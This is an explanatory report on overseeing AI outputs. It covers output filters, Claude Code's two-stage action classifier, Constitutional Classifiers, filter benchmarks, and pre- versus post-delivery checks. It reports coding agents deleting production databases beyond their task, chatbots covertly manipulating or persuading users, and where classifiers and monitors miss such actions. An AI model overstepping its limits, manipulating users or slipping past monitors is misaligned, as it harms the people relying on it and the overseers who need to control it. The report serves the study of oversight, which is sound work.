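The third method is nearly as fast as unchecked streaming because the filter checks a sentence faster than the model writes one. But if the filter flags the second sentence, the reader has already seen the first. On average across five tests, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies, since every sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The tests concentrate on sensitive topics, so this rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

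A filter can reduce exposure to harmful text by predicting how harmful an unfinished reply will become. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) had four models continue unfinished replies in several ways, had a judge score how harmful the results were, and trained a filter to predict the average score. The filter flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies on time, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. But "on time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a product that displayed every token immediately could show most of that sentence. The filter was also slightly less accurate than the best one that read complete replies, with an average F1 of 0.82 compared with 0.84.

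Some filters judge every token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses the model's activations to check each token before release. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar filter that gives each token a risk score and lets the application determine what happens when the score gets too high.

The shop has no reason to stream its emails, because a customer receives each one complete. It can hold every draft for several seconds without anyone noticing. A live chat service would have to weigh the wait against the risk of showing part of a bad reply.

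### Two-stage filtering in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode checks an agent's actions with a cascade, in which one filter flags actions using little compute and a second filter uses more compute to judge only those actions. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which the first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most candidates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that many actions skip the classifier. The software automatically allows actions that only read or search files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier checks the rest before they run, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is less detailed and says the classifier reviews each action.

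In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the classifier flags it, in which case the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which might contain instructions that an outsider planted. When Anthropic put this material back, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user authorised. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked some that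 users had plainly requested.

Without earlier results, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job but doesn't say which one, and the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method, as with Auto-review in Codex. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and returns control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

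Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the second stage gains and loses:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 acceptable actions, the first stage would wrongly flag 850 and the full system 40, so the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms. It also clears about 11% of the first stage's correct catches, which lowers the share of overeager actions caught from 93.4% to 83%.

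In general, when the second stage reads only what the first one flags,

final detection rate = first stage's detection rate × share of its catches that the second stage keeps

The same formula applies to false positives. A second stage of this kind cannot catch anything the first stage missed, so Anthropic made the first stage very cautious.

The 17% is a rough estimate, based on about 9 misses in 52 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier did better in the later experiment with 1,053 testers, but the dangerous commands there were deliberately obvious.

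In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. This could be why the second stage lets through some actions that the first stage caught, since reasoning gives a classifier more opportunity to find something that looks like permission. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

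### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also filters conversations with Claude, mainly to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version of this filter. The company wrote a constitution, a set of rules about what Claude may discuss, which allows help with chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. It then generated artificial examples from these rules and trained two classifiers on them, one to screen requests and the other to check replies as Claude wrote them.

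Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The prototype refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points but increased computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The first version judged replies without the requests that prompted them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) replaced its two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the request. Testers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run. The researchers reduced the cost by putting a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced that smaller classifier with a probe on Claude's activations.

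In the final design, the probe screens every conversation while Claude is writing. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual word doesn't trigger a refusal. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the final score combines both verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were. This result is more encouraging than Gorbett and colleagues' results for pairs of probes.

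Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs, with computing cost relative to the older one:

| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

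Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The improvement in the refusal rate is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the researchers measured their own version of the older design alongside the new ones, its rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts all refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

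The evidence that the final design is safer than the older one is promising but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four. But if the two designs were equally safe, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time.

### Comparing filters on price and accuracy

A company that can't build its own filter has many to choose from. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised filters and general language models instructed to act as filters. For checking outputs, they compared 23 systems on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies, each with the request that prompted it.

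| System | Detection rate | False positives | Time per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (best overall) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| WildGuard (median detection rate) | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.18 s | $0.11 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation (free) | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s | $0 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |

Qwen3Guard, a specialised filter, was about as accurate as GPT-5.2, but took about an eighth of the time and cost less than a tenth as much. The general model Ministral 3B had the highest detection rate, at 96.1%, and cost about a cent per 1,000 checks. But it wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless replies, and its lead in detection was not statistically significant. The free filter missed 301 of the 1,000 harmful replies, compared with 42 for Qwen3Guard, so saving money is a poor reason to choose it where misses do serious harm.

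These tests were easier than real use because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content. The tests also included only 300 harmless replies, so a filter that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, which is 26 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final design.

General models may also do better with other instructions. Waibl and colleagues gave them all the same short prompt, but in a separate test on requests, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%. All these tests concern general harms such as violence and fraud, so a good result doesn't show that a system could apply the shop's refund rules.

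### Choosing a threshold

Qwen3Guard labels a reply safe, controversial or unsafe. Its detection rate is 95.8% if a company blocks both controversial and unsafe replies, and 88.8% if the company blocks only unsafe ones. The stricter setting raised no false alarms in the test, but it could raise many on borderline replies, which the test left out. The company has to decide how many wrongful blocks it will accept to avoid a miss.

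A simpler version of Trębacz and colleagues' rule for code-review comments applies here, because an automatic block leaves no comment for a person to check. If the overseer estimates that a draft has a probability *p* of being bad, a miss costs *M* and a wrongful block costs *B*, blocking is cheaper than releasing when

*p* > *B* / (*M* + *B*)

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the overseer should block any draft that is more than 5% likely to be bad. This works only if its estimates are accurate, meaning that about 5% of the drafts it rates 5% likely to be bad really are bad. The developer can test this on labelled examples.

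Some misses are too serious or too uncertain to put a number on. Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the refusal rate they would accept. For most of their tests, they set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, then compared how well the classifiers stopped harmful replies. This avoids having to quantify the harm of a weapons attack, but any refusal limit still implies some judgement about how much harm is worth preventing.

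Auto mode's figures show how the calculation works when a developer has two settings to choose from. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are overeager:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6 | 17 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |

Adding the second stage prevents about 8,092 wrongful blocks but lets through 10.4 more overeager actions. It is therefore worthwhile if a missed action does less than 8,092 / 10.4, or about 778, times as much harm as a wrongful block. If each wrongful block wastes one minute, the second stage saves time overall as long as the average missed action takes less than about 13 hours to fix.

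The limit depends heavily on how common overeager actions are. If they made up 1% of actions instead of 0.1%, it would fall to about 77 minutes.

Some misses also do more harm than others. Restoring a deleted test file may take a minute, while a deleted customer database may be impossible to recover. A developer could therefore use both stages for most actions but ask the user whenever the first stage flags an irreversible action.

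## Why check before delivery instead of afterwards?

The shop could use one overseer to check emails before sending them, or to review them the next day. The refund rules and the verdicts might be identical, and only the timing would differ. The argument for checking first has four premises:

1. Some outputs do harm as soon as someone receives them, and some harm is irreversible.
2. Post-hoc monitoring works only if someone notices a problem and acts in time.
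3. A message that has influenced someone makes that person a poor witness against it.
4. A model can replace a blocked draft at little cost.

Therefore, an early check prevents harm that a later one would only record.

This conclusion is a little too strong, because a later check can sometimes stop the harm or repair it. A later reviewer may also catch more, having more time and knowing what happened next. Suppose an early check catches a share *a* of bad items and a later one catches a share *b*. Suppose also that people can still prevent or repair a share *u* of the harm from the items that the later check catches. Leaving aside false alarms, the early check prevents more harm if

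*a* > *b* × *u*

If the early check catches 80% of bad items and the later one catches 95%, the early check does better as long as people can repair less than 84% of the harm from the items caught later. Both the later check's catch rate and the share of harm people can repair depend on the kind of harm: poor witnesses lower the first, while slow responses and irreversible damage lower the second.

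### A leaked secret

Suppose the assistant copies one customer's home address into an email to another. The shop can ask the recipient to delete the email, but it can't make them forget the address or be sure they didn't pass it on. The recipient has no reason to hide the mistake and may report it within minutes, but by then they have already seen the address. Removing it before sending would have taken a few seconds and left the rest of the email intact, so the case for an early check is very strong.

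Owners can cancel some secrets after a leak. If the assistant sends out an access token, a code that lets software into an account, a check after delivery can prevent most of the harm, but only if the owner cancels the token before anyone uses it.

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how quickly an AI agent can do damage. In April 2026, a coding agent found a token stored on a computer and used it to delete the company's database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reviews coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end, would have reviewed this one only after the database was deleted.

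Limiting what a token can do helps whether or not anyone notices a leak. The token in this case gave access to everything in the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. Railway also offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens covering only the projects a user selects, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog.

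### A deleted database

The PocketOS agent deleted a database without being asked to. According to Abdelwahab, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Computing reports that a single command removed the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that Railway initially indicated it couldn't recover the database or any backups. Within days, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

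Whether a deletion can be undone depends partly on how engineers design the system. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the same 48-hour period to that interface.

This makes post-hoc monitoring much more useful, because someone who notices the deletion the next morning can reverse it. Deletions that an overseer would have wrongly approved can also be undone. But a company can still lose a day's business while its database is missing, and attempts to restore data sometimes fail. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly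 deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

An overseer would have had a good chance of blocking the PocketOS deletion, because the command had nothing to do with the agent's task. It is harder to catch an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy. If the agent calls the database a test copy, an overseer that reads only this description and the command has little reason to object. To catch the mistake, the overseer would have to look up which database the command refers to.

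### A manipulative reply from a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots offer friendship or emotional support. Suppose a user mentions plans to meet friends, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and that nobody else understands the user so well. The user might cancel the plans at once. A reviewer who reads the exchange a week later can have the chatbot retrained, but by then the user has already missed seeing their friends. The user is also unlikely to complain about a reply that seemed affectionate.

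Experiments on covert influence support the claim that people are bad at noticing when they are being influenced. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a promoted book, close to chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, but only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% reported noticing bias.

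Telling participants afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted had little effect. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after the disclosure. This suggests that a later correction often won't reverse a decision. It doesn't prove lasting harm, because the promoted books were a random selection and some participants might have liked theirs anyway.

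*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, who received biased autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about social issues. Their stated attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions supported. According to The Transmitter, most people didn't notice the influence, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference.

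People who do notice can be accurate. In Salvi and colleagues' main persuasion group, about 80% of the books these people identified as promoted really were. A company with many users might therefore learn of a problem from a small minority of them. But it can't rely on satisfaction ratings, because The Transmitter also reports that people trusted flattering chatbots more and often called them "objective" or "fair".

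### SHIELD

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tested a supervising model called SHIELD. It checks each exchange for five problems: encouraging over-attachment, crossing boundaries, harmful role-play, manipulating the user into staying, and encouraging isolation from other people. If it finds one, it adds a warning, but the user still receives the companion's reply unchanged.

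The researchers gave 100 artificial prompts to five models, and one of them, an experienced psychotherapist, labelled the replies. Here are the results for the 497 conversations in which SHIELD gave a verdict:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning replies | 38 | 26 | 64 |
| Acceptable replies | 22 | 411 | 433 |

The number of concerning replies stayed at 64, and only the number without a warning fell. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a fall in concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. No users took part, so the study can't show whether the warnings would have protected anyone.

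SHIELD detected 59% of the concerning replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable ones. More than half of the false warnings were about replies from one small model, Gemma 3 1B. About 63% of all warnings were correct, but many of the prompts were written to provoke bad replies. If only 1% of replies in ordinary use were concerning, about 11% of the warnings would be correct. The test also used single replies, while an unhealthy attachment may develop over weeks.

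A developer could use the same verdicts to block replies and have the chatbot try again. Suppose each new draft has an independent chance *r* of being bad, and the chatbot keeps writing until one passes. With detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

share of released replies that are bad = *r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]

With SHIELD's error rates and an *r* of 12.9%, about 6% of released replies would be concerning. But some messages may draw a bad reply almost every time. If *r* is 90%, then 79% of released replies would be bad, because SHIELD would usually miss a bad draft before the chatbot wrote a good one. A blocked draft is therefore easy to replace only if the model can write a good replacement. If it can't, a fixed message or a referral to a person is safer.

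### AI Watchdog

SHIELD's warnings never reached real users, but *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested warnings on people during live conversations. Each of 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate model read each exchange, and in two of the five groups an animated dog barked when that model detected manipulation. The warning came after the reply appeared but before the participant decided what to do.

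| What participants received | Share of manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only dismissible warnings produced a statistically significant reduction compared with no intervention. In one decision, the chatbot promoted a hotel with lower ratings and higher prices than the alternative. Half of the people who received no intervention chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissible warnings.

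A check can therefore help after delivery if it comes before the person acts. However, each group had only 30 people, and the choices had no real consequences. The detector also raised about four false alarms per participant. The paper doesn't report whether people also rejected more good suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from general suspicion.

Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, although every reply had a button for flagging it. This fits the idea that people are bad at noticing manipulation, but some may have noticed and not bothered to click. When the researchers later asked participants how much manipulation had been present, the average answers were near the middle of the scale.

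The successful warnings changed what people did but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a monitor that gives such warnings is "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first", which a company could also use to steer people for its own purposes. They want independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot. They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device, because it could otherwise reveal which users are easiest to influence. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow manipulative suggestions and reported less awareness of them.

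Blocking the reply would avoid this second attempt at persuasion, but it would also take the decision away from the user. Neither SHIELD nor AI Watchdog tested blocking.

### A slightly slanted answer repeated for weeks

Some harms exist only as a pattern across many replies, so a filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect them. Suppose an assistant should recommend two equally good suppliers equally often, but recommends one of them 60% of the time. Each recommendation is reasonable, so the filter wouldn't block it. But over 400 answers, the favoured supplier would get about 240 recommendations instead of 200. Chance alone would rarely move the count more than 20 away from 200, so a review of the logs would show the bias.

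Checks after delivery may find a pattern of covert persuasion only once users have changed their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether such persuasion works on 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

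Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert effect amounted to about 1 percentage point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation to about 21 points.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. Even among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

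These results weaken the case for an early check on slow political persuasion, because there seems to be time for a later one. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could repeatedly ask it the same questions and look for changes. User ratings could also help reveal it. On a five-point scale, users in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased than users of the ordinary version did. A difference that small would mean nothing in one person's rating, but a company could detect it by comparing large groups.

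The risk may be greater when users ask about the subject themselves. In an earlier part of the experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media. A chatbot instructed to present it favourably moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, every conversation was a chance to promote a book. A slanted shopping assistant could therefore do considerable harm before a monthly audit revealed the pattern.

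Velez and colleagues also studied only one issue and used deliberately restrained instructions, and participants knew they were in a study. They caution that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### Errors that nobody sees

When a pre-delivery check wrongly passes an email, the shop's records show only that the email passed. Post-hoc monitors also miss faults without any sign, but people tend to stop looking once they trust a filter. If the shop cancels its weekly review because every email has already been checked, a missed fault may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Reading a random sample of passed emails would help, though it would find few of the rarest faults.

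Wrongful blocks can be even harder to discover. A customer who receives a bad email can complain about it. But if the overseer blocks a correct promise of a refund and the assistant sends a refusal instead, the customer never learns that the first draft existed, and so cannot appeal the block. When a moderator deletes someone's post, the person who wrote it at least knows what it said. The shop could reduce this problem by keeping blocked drafts, having people review some of them, and telling customers how to ask for a second decision.

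SHIELD wrongly warned about 22 acceptable replies, but people could still have read them. If it had blocked replies instead, it would have withheld those 22 along with the 38 concerning ones.

A filter also checks only for what its policy describes. When Ben-Zion and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety filter, as the supervising model, it detected none of the 64 concerning replies, perhaps because Meta built it to recognise more obvious dangers. The policy's wording also affects detection. The standard version of SHIELD detected 59.4% of concerning replies when its policy defined the five problems in detail, but only 29.7% when the policy just named them.

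In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. They also warn that every safeguard has limits and some misuse is hard to detect, so developers may need several layers. A later reviewer can notice a kind of fault that nobody had thought to name, which another filter with the same policy can't do.

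### Reviewing 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, combines early checks with later review to oversee its AI coach, which people can use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

While one model writes the coach's reply, another checks the client's message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist. Otherwise, it delivers the coach's reply. This check happens before delivery, but it doesn't look for faults in the coach's reply, so the software could still deliver bad advice.

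Another model later scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians read some of the conversations, giving priority to those with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length, and also read a random sample of unflagged ones. They confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones.

The clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily interrupting conversations and sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. The company changed the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that this reduced unnecessary interruptions without making the check worse at detecting real danger.

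The clinicians also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes. It received so much of the earlier conversation that it gradually adopted the client's view. A single sympathetic reply could be harmless, but a long series might encourage someone to end a friendship without considering the friend's side. The company shortened the conversation history given to the model, and Scult and colleagues report that this measurably reduced the problem.

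The paper doesn't report how many dangerous messages the safety model missed or give figures for either improvement. It has no comparison group without these checks. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The paper is therefore better evidence of how early checks and later review can work together than of how safe the coach is.

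Later review may prevent more harm by improving the system than by repairing individual mistakes. Suppose an early check stops 80% of bad replies, and reviewers find half of the rest in time to repair half the harm those replies cause. Those repairs reduce the harm from 20% to 15% of what it would have been without any checks. But if the reviewers also fix the cause of half the bad replies, they could roughly halve the harm in every later week.

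### What early checking removes, leaves and creates

When an overseer catches a fault before delivery, the shop doesn't need to respond quickly. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint, wake an engineer at night, ask a stranger to delete an address, or persuade anyone that a message misled them.

Checking earlier doesn't solve the problem of shared errors or a biased overseer. A later check may even have an advantage, because new evidence can arrive in the meantime. For example, the customer might send a photograph of the receipt that exposes a mistake neither model had noticed.

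Checking before delivery also creates delay. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that people may reject or turn off a safety system that noticeably slows their conversations. They add that AI companion companies that make money by keeping users engaged may resist such systems.

Checking before delivery also gives whoever writes the policy power over what people read, and that policy may not be in readers' interest. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, for example, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether each mention of basic income seemed natural or forced. If a mention seemed forced and was in the reply's closing paragraph, the software removed that paragraph before the participant saw it. As the researchers intended, this made the persuasion harder to notice.

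## Dividing the work between people and AI overseers

An AI overseer can catch more faults than a person without doing everything that person did. The employee who reviewed the shop's emails also heard customers' complaints, questioned rules that made no sense and took responsibility for mistakes. If the shop gives the checking to an AI overseer, people still have to do this other work, and they also have to find out whether the overseer works.

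### Complementarity

A person and an AI system are complementary if they can do better together than either does alone because they make mistakes on different items. Suppose two judges are each right about 80 of 100 drafts. Working together gains them nothing if they are wrong about the same 20, but if they have no errors in common, at least one of them is right about every draft.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included recognising dangerous plans, detecting lies by AI models and checking facts. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. At least three people judged each item in each version of the test, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

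People working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Someone who always chose the right answer when either side had it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. In general,

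largest possible gain over the better judge = the smaller of the two shares where only one judge is right

Here that is 12.7 percentage points. A second model offered less than people did. People's errors correlated with a model's at about 0.41, while Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. Always choosing correctly between the two models would have given 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for pairing either model with people on the same items.

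These figures come from tasks that are difficult for models. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which a model had scored below 70%. They rejected some tests of AI monitoring because models already scored about 96%, so people could have added at most about 4 points. However, the participants were paid online workers, and specialists might correct more of a model's mistakes.

### Why the gain did not appear

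The 78.0% figure depends on somebody knowing whether to choose the human answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried to get closer to that figure by giving people AI help and by using rules to choose between the two answers.

In one form of help, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But these averages hide a large change in which items people got right:

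| Form of help | People's accuracy when the model was wrong | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| List of answers (Claude Sonnet) | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | Rose by 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | Rose by 11.5 points |

People with AI help therefore did better on items the model already had right but made about two-fifths fewer useful corrections. With the list of answers, the share of items that only people got right would fall from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect method of choosing between the people's answers and the model's would score only about 72%.

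Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In the lie-detection test, when the model's top answer was wrong but the list included the right one, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer. The smaller questions often left people little to do; on one dataset, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of them.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the versions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the fall. On two datasets, the models that gave help couldn't search the web, while the versions used for comparison could. Still, under both forms of help, accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, which is what automation bias would produce.

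Rules for choosing between answers did no better. A typical rule used the human answer when the model's confidence was low. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, those rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better judge alone.

The main problem with dividing the work by confidence is that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. If you pick one correct and one incorrect answer from Claude Sonnet at random, the correct one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for the human judges, using their level of agreement as the measure of confidence. Guessing would give 50%. Under a rule based on the model's confidence, people also never review the items where the model is confidently wrong.

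Shi and colleagues suggest collecting people's judgements before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict. In earlier research they cite, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. An employee at the shop could similarly see the order record and the refund rules, but not the overseer's decision.

### Human takeover at Alibaba

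Escalation also divides the work, because an algorithm decides which cases a person handles. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied escalation in a service with real customers.

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao into two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them handled non-routine chats themselves and supervised an AI agent that handled the routine ones. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. A monitoring algorithm transferred a routine chat to the agent's supervisor if the problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also take over a chat at any time.

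Routine chats became about 15% shorter in the group with the AI agent, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week didn't change significantly. Ratings of the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Routine chats made up 5.8% of the total, so the average rating across all chats didn't change significantly.

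Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 chats that the agent had started with similar chats handled entirely by people:

| How a person became involved | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
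| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper estimates duration on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts those estimates to percentages.)

Workers could therefore rescue a chat when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, although this took longer. They did worse with frustrated customers. The algorithm tended to detect frustration late, and Wang and colleagues argue that workers then made less effort because they saw little hope of recovery. Workers did send fewer messages after taking over these chats, but the difference was modest, with an average of 8.9 compared with 10.0 after technical problems.

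The comparison by type of takeover is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but customer frustration was not randomly assigned. The researchers matched similar chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker. But the algorithm had picked out visibly unhappy customers, some of whom might also have given a low rating to a person. The estimate of −0.93 therefore probably exaggerates the harm done by late takeover. Customers rated only 17% of chats, the agent dates from 2024, and one of the researchers works for Alibaba.

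A manager who relies on escalation and reads only the escalated chats would miss problems in the chats that nobody took over. Customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower but came back no more often than usual, so the agent may have solved their problems in a way they disliked.

### Flags, samples and planted faults

A company's human reviewers can use their time in three main ways. They can review what the AI overseer flags, review a random sample that includes work it passed, or write the policy and test the overseer with planted faults.

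Of the shop's 1,000 draft emails, the overseer flagged 78, of which 40 were bad and 38 acceptable. It passed the other 922, of which 10 were bad. An employee who reads only the flagged drafts can release the 38 that the overseer wrongly stopped, but won't see the 10 bad ones it passed and can't tell whether it missed 10 or 100.

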